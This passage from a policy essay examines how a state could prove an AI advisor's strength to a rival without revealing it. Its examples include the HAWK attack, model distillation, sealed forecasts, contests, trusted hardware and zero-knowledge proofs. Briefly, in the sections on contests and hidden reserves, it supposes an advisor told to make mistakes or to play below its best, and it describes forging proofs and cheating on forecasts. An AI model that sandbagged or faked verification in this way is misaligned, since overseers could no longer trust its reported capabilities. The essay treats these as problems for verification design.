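Anthropic was much more open about an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or a software update. HAWK was designed to withstand future quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves its key strength. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

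Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each lost bit halves the work needed for an attack. Halving a scheme's strength from 128 bits to 64 therefore makes an attack 2<sup>64</sup> times easier, or about 18 billion billion times.

Anthropic published an attack on the HAWK signature scheme on 28 July, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). This speed is a poor guide to how fast a rival could counter other advantages, because nobody had deployed HAWK and its designers only had to make an announcement. Replacing a signature scheme in millions of devices can take years.

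The publication would have been an efficient way to impress a state, although deterring one was not its stated purpose either. Cryptographers anywhere could check the attack without trusting Anthropic's account of it. Nobody relied on HAWK, so the attack had no value as a weapon. Anthropic therefore proved a skill that could matter a great deal to a military without giving away a secret that a military could use. It also kept the model to itself, and publishing one result in full reveals much less than explaining how to build the system that produced it.

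A government could look for similar problems on which to demonstrate its AI advisor, ideally ones that are very hard to solve, easy for others to check, and unrelated to the government's plans. Lewis made a similar suggestion, to demonstrate a secret computer on a civilian scientific problem. But a system that can break a signature scheme may still misjudge a foreign leader.

### Weaknesses announced without details

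On 5 December 2026, after telling the US government, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that while testing unreleased models they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) names no algorithms and withholds the methods. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Once again, the stated purpose wasn't to deter a state.

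Some defenders began to act before the public knew why. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the newer standards. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their switch to the first half of 2027. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a US briefing, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Investors reacted too, and Bitcoin's price fell sharply.

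Beijing and Moscow have less reason than allies to rely on the British agency's word. The companies' new deadlines may persuade them more, because switching early is expensive and disruptive, and a company would gain little by doing it over a weakness that didn't exist. The announcement is too recent for any change in Chinese or Russian policy to be visible.

Even this short statement could help a rival find the weaknesses. The rival's cryptographers now know that there is something to find and that they needn't search the newer standards. According to Bloomingbit (December 2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Each reassuring detail about a withheld method is therefore likely to narrow the search. In a hypothetical case where such details ruled out fifteen of twenty algorithms, a rival could put four times as much effort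 into each of the other five.

The secret may not last long anyway. If two companies found weaknesses separately, a third with similar models could probably do the same. Lewis argues that a government loses less by revealing a capability near the end of its useful life. The United States could still lose some intelligence because of the announcement. Foreign governments that rely on the older algorithms now have a reason to replace them, as Moscow replaced its codes after Baldwin read out its telegrams in 1927. A government that cared only about spying on rivals would have preferred to keep the weaknesses secret, but its own banks and ministries would have stayed exposed for longer.

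### Copying a model from its answers

Anthropic could describe Mythos without letting rivals copy it, but a company that sells access to a model runs a greater risk of having it copied. In distillation, developers ask a strong "teacher" model many questions, collect its answers, and train a weaker "student" model to give similar ones. They don't need the teacher's code or inside knowledge of how it works.

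Distillation can be very cheap. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained a small Llama model from Meta on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, for about $600. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, uses the experiment to show how little it costs to reproduce a leading model's behaviour. But the $600 didn't include Llama's original training, which he puts at $82,000. The experiment also only taught Llama to follow instructions and didn't make it match the OpenAI model in everything.

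On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported that month. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competing products. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026).

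The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Elbaum calls it a major driver and points out that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Arena leaderboard fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7% in 2026. Better Chinese research would also have narrowed the gap, so the figure doesn't show how much distillation contributed.

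Restricted models offer a better test. A Chinese commentary translated by ChinaTalk argues that once companies stop offering their best models to the public, competitors can't distil them and will struggle even to find out how they work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the South China Morning Post that Claude Fable 5, the public model of the same class as Mythos, came with restrictions that were much harder to get around. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse, including distillation, from December 2025 to August 2026, found only one case involving a model of this class. If distillation is the main reason Chinese companies have kept up, they should fall behind as American companies restrict their strongest models, and if they don't, the American official was probably wrong.

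The risk of a rival distilling a government's AI advisor depends on how the government demonstrates it. A rival can't distil the advisor from an announcement alone. If the government published 200 of the advisor's forecasts, the rival would have far fewer examples than the Stanford researchers used, and none of the intelligence behind the forecasts. Letting the rival's officials question the advisor freely would be much riskier.

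A rival may also find out about the advisor without breaking into anything. Elbaum notes that the Pentagon's most advanced systems depend on models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so a rival can learn a good deal from the public versions. He proposes that the Pentagon station staff at these companies and, when a model has an important new ability, get exclusive access to it for a time before the public release. This would hide the advantage for a limited period, which may be all that is possible when companies make their money by selling it.

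Preventing distillation may increase the risk of a preventive strike by a rival that no longer expects to catch up. The IDC analysts' complaint about a gap that China can't quickly close is a mild form of the fear of being left behind. The copying annoys Washington, but it may also make Beijing more patient. That doesn't mean the United States should give its best models away.

### Chinese fears about nuclear missiles

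The most serious Chinese fears are that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster, which no American company has demonstrated. China's deterrent depends on enough of these missiles surviving a first strike to hit back. *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports this worry among Chinese military researchers, summarising a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies published in November 2026.

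Some of the worry is about advice and decisions. Two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could shorten the American nuclear decision process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. A president might still want the full half hour, since faster decisions aren't necessarily better. But if Chinese leaders believed the estimate, they might feel they had to decide faster too, which would make a false alarm more dangerous for both countries.

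These fears weren't simply a response to Mythos. *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, had given a full page to AGI and war in January 2025, according to the introduction to an English translation, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2026). Chinese researchers could infer a possible threat from the American lead in chips and from general progress in AI. The case is therefore closer to ambiguity than to a demonstration. China doesn't know how good American AI is at finding missiles, and its researchers plan for the possibility that the AI is very good.

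China has been making its nuclear forces larger and harder to destroy. Fear of American AI has probably added to this build-up, but China had other reasons to begin it. Satellite photographs had already revealed large new silo fields in 2021, before the current generation of AI models existed. China has now built some 320 missile silos in its northern deserts, and it test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026. It has about 620 warheads, and forecasters widely expect about 1,000 by 2030, while the United States and Russia each have about 1,800 deployed.

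The PLA also wants its own AI advisors. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* describes the PLA's interest in systems that process huge volumes of public data to support strategic decisions, and says this calls for a rethink of military signalling and deterrence. If the PLA acquires such systems, one of them might analyse an American demonstration before any person does, so the United States would have to consider how both the system and a general would interpret its message. CSET also recommends that Washington prepare to counter Chinese decision-support systems, so American analysts react to news of a rival's AI advisors much as Chinese analysts do.

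### Fear that deters and fear that arms

Evidence that China fears American AI does not show that American AI deters China. Fear deters a government if it makes the government give up a challenge it would otherwise have made. It leads to a build-up if the government buys weapons, copies the technology or protects itself in response. The same fear can have both effects at different times.

Suppose a rival will challenge the leader over an island if it puts its chance of winning above 0.5. It first estimates the chance at 0.6, but a demonstration lowers its estimate to 0.3, so it drops the challenge. It spends the next five years on its own AI and on countermeasures, which bring its estimate back up to 0.55. The demonstration has prevented a war for five years but left the leader with a better-armed rival. Whether this was worthwhile depends on what happens in those years, such as whether the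 two governments settle the dispute or the leader improves as fast as the rival does.

AlphaGo was followed by a build-up of research, and Mythos by a request for access, plans for countermeasures and many complaints. There is no known dispute in either case in which China was ready to act but held back because of American AI. This is weak evidence against deterrence, because the companies weren't trying to influence any dispute and governments seldom announce that they have been deterred. The evidence for a build-up is stronger, but AI was one of several causes of it.

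A build-up can make a crisis safer. If China puts more missiles on submarines that are hard to find, its leaders have less reason to fear a surprise attack and so to launch early. Missiles in silos are easier to find, and if China's leaders came to rely on launching them before American warheads arrived, they would have only minutes to judge whether a warning was real. The state ahead in AI should therefore consider what kind of forces a demonstration would lead its rival to build, as well as how many.

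### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Fear has also helped bring the American and Chinese governments into talks. Before Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

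The United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both governments, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. In its account of the leaders' meeting, China added that AI must stay under human control, which echoes their 2024 agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

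The channel addresses a different problem than a demonstration of strength would. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes the kind of emergency that worries experts in an unofficial dialogue between the US and China. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the government apparently under attack might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had ordered it. A quick message could prevent a war without revealing how good either country's AI advisors are.

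Lonergan points out that the arrangement includes no verification or enforcement and wouldn't change the balance of AI power. She compares it to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which were voluntary steps meant to make rivals more transparent to each other and accidents less likely to escalate. Such a channel can't prove an advantage or make a promise of restraint binding, but a state could use it after a demonstration to explain privately what the demonstration did and didn't mean.

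Distrust may limit even this modest use. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* reports that in August, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, attacked Anthropic and wrote that American proposals for "control" were really an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies. Chinese officials who share this view might see a private briefing on American AI as pressure. In mid-November, before the next round of talks, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

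## Methods for proving an advantage without giving it away

A government that wants to prove how good its AI advisors are has much the same problem as an inventor selling an unpatented idea. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described the paradox that buyers can't know what information is worth until they have it, and once they have it, they no longer need to pay.

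*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of John Harrison, the English clockmaker who worked out how to find longitude at sea. He showed his clock to the officials in charge of a large prize, and they kept changing the requirements. He needed about forty years and the help of King George III to get his reward.

A state that proves it has excellent AI advisors wants something in return, such as the rival dropping a claim. The rival won't concede anything until it has seen good evidence, but if that evidence also helps it fight better, it will then concede less. Arrow notes that the paradox disappears when a seller of information keeps legal rights over how others use it, but no court could stop a rival government from using what it had learned.

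Arrow mentions that buyers may judge information by what similar information has been worth in the past. A rival could likewise judge an advisor by its record, without seeing the advice that matters in the current dispute. Sealed forecasts and contests on neutral problems can create such a record.

### Sealed forecasts

A state can publish a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of a document containing its advisor's forecasts, then release the document after the events. Even a slight change to the document would produce a completely different hash, so others can recompute it and confirm that the forecasts are the original ones. Anthropic published hashes of this kind for unpatched software flaws.

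The state should add a long random number to the document before hashing it. Ten yes-or-no questions have only 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible sets of answers. Without the random number, a rival could hash all of them almost instantly and see which one matched.

The rival eventually learns what the advisor predicted and how often it was right, but not how the advisor works. It also can't spoil a forecast by reacting to it early. But an opened forecast can still point to a source. If the advisor correctly predicted a secret cabinet vote, the rival might start looking for a spy, or credit the prediction entirely to one. Forecasting public events in other countries avoids much of this problem.

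One way to cheat is to find several documents with the same hash. Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger did this in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* (2007). They published the hash of a document that supposedly named the next president, but they had prepared twelve documents with that hash, each naming a different person. They used a PlayStation 3 to exploit a known weakness in the hash function MD5, which they wanted people to stop using. Newer functions are much stronger, but a rival might worry that a state with superb AI had found a weakness in one of them. The rival could ask for hashes from two unrelated functions, so that the state would have to defeat both to cheat.

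A cruder way to fake foresight works with any hash function. Suppose a state hashes each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers to ten yes-or-no questions and scatters the hashes among newspapers, law firms and obscure websites. After the events, it reveals the correct set and keeps quiet about the other 1,023. Someone tossing a coin would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect score, so the state looks skilled at forecasting even though it predicted nothing.

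If nine correct answers out of ten are impressive enough, the state needs only 128 sets of answers. It can choose sixteen sets for the first seven questions so that, whatever happens, one of them has at most one mistake, and then combine each with all eight possible sets for the last three.

The state could seal many sets of answers and reveal only the good ones, so the rival must be able to see that only one set was sealed. The two governments could agree on the questions and a deadline, and the state could give the rival's embassy a single hash of its answers. Only that hash would count, and if the state failed to reveal the answers behind it, they would all be counted as wrong.

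An honest state also benefits from such rules. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can secretly run more and show only some of the results. If the audience is unsure enough about how many extra experiments the sender can run, and the sender could gain by picking among the results, the sender does worse than if it could run only the promised one. A state that could have sealed extra forecasts may therefore lose credibility even if it sealed none.

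Ten honest forecasts wouldn't prove much either. An advisor that is right 80% of the time gets all ten right only about 11% of the time, while coin flips get at least eight right about 5% of the time. The rival also wants to know whether the advisor is better than its own. It would need about 290 questions for each advisor to have an 80% chance of telling one that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time, or fewer if both answered the same questions. That many bare answers would be of little use for distillation, but waiting for the events could take months or years, so a state would have to start long before a crisis.

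### Contests on neutral problems

A contest gives results sooner. The state's advisor could compete on a problem unrelated to any current dispute, such as a strategy game, as in AlphaGo's matches, or a campaign from a past war. The two governments could agree on a large pool of problems, have a referee draw one shortly before the contest, and let the rival choose the opponent. A rival that picks its own best officers or AI system will find it harder to explain away a defeat.

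A contest shows the rival how well the advisor handles one type of problem, while the state keeps its intelligence, real plans and the model itself secret. The contest still reveals something because, as Arrow says of information in general, using it productively exposes at least part of it. A rival that studied a hundred recorded games might notice that the advisor gives up territory too readily or underestimates bluffs.

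One drawback of using past campaigns is that an AI model planning Napoleon's moves at Waterloo has probably read hundreds of accounts of what he did wrong. The organisers could disguise the campaign or change the forces and the terrain, but then they could no longer rely on the historical record to judge the plans. They would need a simulation to determine who won, and the loser could blame the simulation. A game with fixed rules avoids that dispute but is less like a war.

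A state could cheat by training a system for one particular game, getting secret help from human experts, or using far more computing power than it could sustain for everyday advice. Drawing the problem late makes it harder to train for, and supervisors could limit the computing power and keep the experts out. Supervisors could do much less about a state that deliberately played below its best.

### Trusted testers and secure hardware

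A state could instead let a neutral organisation test the advisor in private and announce only the result. The rival might learn that the advisor beat the rival's system in 70 of 100 exercises, without seeing any of them. The state could cheat by submitting a better system than the one its leaders use. It would also risk someone on the tester's staff working for the rival. Washington and Beijing would struggle to find an organisation they both trusted with their best military AI.

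Secure hardware reduces the need to trust people. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a computer designed to run a program without letting even the machine's owner read or change it. The TEE also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running.

Stephenson and colleagues use TEEs for "NDAI agreements", named after non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). An inventor and an investor each send an AI agent into the TEE. The inventor's agent explains the whole invention, and the investor's agent evaluates it and can make an offer up to a fixed budget. If both agents accept, the TEE releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either refuses, the TEE deletes the session, so the investor's agent forgets the invention, which a human investor couldn't do.

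Two states in a dispute would have to change the design, because an NDAI agreement gives the buyer the invention. The TEE might instead release only the terms of a settlement, or a verdict on whether the rival's chance of winning is below 0.5. The rival's agent could question the advisor at length and even read a war plan, but report only that result to its government. In the bargaining example at the start, that result would have been enough to prevent the war.

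Someone might break into the hardware, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among TEEs from different providers, so that no one can read it unless *k* of them collude. Let *p* be the chance of detecting each provider's breach and *C* the penalty if they are caught. The secret is safe if its value is no more than

*kC* × [1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>] / (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

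With a 50% chance of detection and a $1 billion penalty, relying on one provider protects a secret worth up to $1 billion, while a system that three providers would have to collude to break protects one worth up to $21 billion. The formula is less reassuring for governments, because a war plan may be worth more to a rival than any fine, and the rival can shield a provider from punishment. China and the United States would also have reason to distrust a TEE built by a company from the other country.

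Even with perfect hardware, a state could load a fake war plan into the TEE, and the rival's agent might lack the intelligence reports it needed to recognize it as fake.

The agents may also misjudge when it is safe to talk. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten language models act for an inventor in 2,000 runs and scored how much they disclosed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.45 when the prompt only said the model was in a TEE and 0.47 when an attestation supported this. When the attestation failed, the average dropped to 0.09 and all ten models disclosed less. When it succeeded, seven models disclosed more, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash cut their disclosure by about 71%.

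The experiment used simulated attestations, and newer models may do better. But Bottazzi and Park also surprisingly found that AI players in the board game Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate under NDAI protection. A government could have good hardware and still fail to reach an agreement because its agent was too suspicious.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data that went into it. A state could publish a hash of its advisor's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The rival would send questions, and the state would return the answers with a proof that the model with those weights had produced them, without revealing the weights. The rival would know that no human expert had helped and that the state hadn't switched models between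 questions.

Such proofs already exist for running and fine-tuning language models, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). They take much longer to produce than to check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that one system took 388 seconds to prove a single run of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and about 2.4 seconds to check the proof. The paper's own method is thousands of times faster, but each proof includes some of the model's weights and internal values, which a government would be unlikely to want to send to a rival.

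Proofs are harder to produce for larger models. *NanoZK* (2026) measured proofs for a complete model layer only at small sizes and extrapolated to the scale of GPT-2, a model from 2019. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which covers proofs of how a model was trained, estimates the resources needed for models with up to 13 billion parameters, but it adds up figures for separate operations instead of proving a whole training run. Proving that a small model produced a short answer is therefore feasible, but proving that one of today's best models produced a long strategic analysis probably isn't.

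Faster proofs still wouldn't show that the advice was good. A state could prove that its model predicted a blockade would fail, but only events could show whether the prediction was right. The proofs would be more useful alongside another method. For example, they could show that the same model made all 290 sealed forecasts.

A true proof can also mislead. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who receives proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds while using very little gasoline. The buyer expects a forklift but gets an elephant. Similarly, a rival might ask for proof that an advisor had won 95% of its simulated wars without asking who chose the opponents.

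Google tried this kind of proof in March 2026. It had found ways for a future quantum computer to break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin among other things, with about a twentieth of the hardware that earlier estimates suggested. Google published a zero-knowledge proof of the result but withheld the designs, called circuits, so that attackers couldn't use them (Babbush and Neven, 2026, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*).

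Within weeks, the security company Trail of Bits had forged a proof that it had a circuit better than Google's on every measure. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the company exploited bugs in Google's software so that the forgery passed Google's own verification program. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were still correct, but the episode shows that a rival would have to inspect the software behind a proof as well as the mathematics.

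The secret lasted 63 days, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published circuits that roughly matched Google's. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, reports that Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, then conceded that the secrecy had failed. The proof had drawn attention to the problem and shown that a solution existed, and an earlier paper by Google's team already contained the main technique. Gidney added that people also learn from such a proof whom to pressure for the details.

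Stephenson and colleagues argued that, during the Manhattan Project, merely confirming that the United States had achieved a controlled chain reaction would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends. The same risk applies to an AI advisor whose advantage comes from one clever training method.

### Disclosure in return for a promise

Sometimes a state can't prove its strength without also exposing a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, ask what would happen if the state could reveal both on the condition that its rival didn't exploit the weakness. Their example is an army with a hidden weak point, but it applies equally well to an AI advisor that can be fooled by a certain kind of false report.

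Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would win a war with probability 0.7 if its AI advisor is strong and 0.4 if the advisor is weak, and that war would do each side damage worth 0.1 of the prize. The rival doesn't know whether the advisor is strong and makes a single offer. The state would accept 0.3 of the prize if its advisor is weak, but would need 0.6 if the advisor is strong. If the rival thinks the chance of a strong advisor is below 0.6, it does best to offer 0.3 and risk a war.

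A strong state could let the rival's experts inspect its AI advisor, and the rival would then raise its offer to 0.6. But the experts would also discover which false reports fool the advisor. If the rival's use of such reports reduced the state's payoff by 0.15, the state would end up with 0.45, less than the 0.6 it expects from fighting, so it does not reveal its advantage and goes to war.

With conditional disclosure, each side hands its decisions to a program that can respond to the other side's program. The state's program allows the inspection only if the rival's program is bound to offer a strong state 0.65 and not to exploit the weakness. The strong state then gets 0.65 instead of 0.6, and the rival keeps 0.35 instead of the 0.2 it would expect from war. If the inspection finds a weak advisor, the state gets 0.3, the same as before. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that programs like these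 can support any efficient outcome that gives each side at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to punish it.

The result relies on the strong assumptions that a state can withhold information but can't fake it, and that the programs control what each side does, so neither government can change its mind after the inspection. It also assumes that each side can verify what the other's program will do, and that both share a trustworthy source of random numbers. The model needs no outside enforcer, but DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no current human institution or AI system has the required transparency and power to commit.

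The programs could also wait for each other forever if each discloses only after seeing that the other will. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making each program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability. A cheat can exploit this, but if the probability is 1%, it can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

Under one proposal, AI agents would place copies of themselves in a secure box so that the programs could inspect each other safely. The copies could read each other's full code but report only the agreed results, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. This resembles an NDAI agreement and would need equally secure hardware.

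Governments would find the binding programs hardest to accept. Leaders can ignore any bargain their AI advisor makes, because it only advises them. If the rival's generals learned how to fool the advisor, their government's promise not to do so would mean little in a war. The promise is safer if knowledge of the weakness never leaves the box, but the rival's leaders would then have to trust their own agent's report of the other state's strength.

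A state may not need conditional disclosure if it can prove its strength without exposing its weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) point out in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* that a country that could reveal its chance of winning this way could settle the dispute by ordinary disclosure. Sealed forecasts and neutral contests are attempts to provide such proof. Conditional disclosure would be most useful when the rival insists on seeing the whole model.

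### Real crises, hidden reserves and restraint

A rival may accept the result of a contest but doubt that it applies to a real crisis, which lacks a game's fixed rules and clear goal and may depend on what one frightened leader believes. In Payne's simulations, a model that predicted its opponents well in games without deadlines lost badly when a deadline changed how one of them behaved.

A rival might settle even if it remains fairly sceptical that the advisor's skill carries over to war. In the first bargaining example, the two sides could settle once the rival's estimate of its own chance of winning fell from 0.6 to 0.5. Suppose a contest convinces the rival that its chance is 0.3 if the skill carries over and 0.6 if it doesn't. Its estimate falls to 0.5 if it thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the skill carries over.

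It is much harder to show that an advantage is small. Winning a contest proves that a state's advisor is at least good enough to win, but not that the state has nothing better. It might have entered its second-best system or told its best one to make mistakes. A rival that remembers how the United States allegedly misled the Soviet Union about stealth may also suspect that the display is a distraction. Proof of a minimum is enough to correct a rival that is merely overconfident, but a rival that fears the state is about to become dominant needs to know the maximum.

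Monitoring data centres might help to set a maximum. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare very large training runs in advance and let inspectors check records from the chips. This would give each side some warning of new systems, but it wouldn't reveal how good existing ones were at strategy.

Inspections can reassure rivals, but they can also expose secrets by giving those rivals a chance to spy. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspections. Daley adds that a country expecting a lasting and decisive lead in AI would have little reason to accept being monitored, because monitoring would warn its rival and help the rival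 respond. That country may therefore be the least willing to offer reassurance, even though its rivals need it most.

None of the four methods shows what a state will do with its advantage. A perfect forecasting record is equally consistent with a government that wants peace and one that is waiting for the right moment to attack, so the state still has to make its restraint credible. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, the rival promises not to exploit the state's weakness, but the state doesn't promise anything about how it will use its strength in later years. Their programs could in principle bind both sides, but the state would then have to give up control over some of its future decisions just when its advisors were helping it gain more from those decisions.
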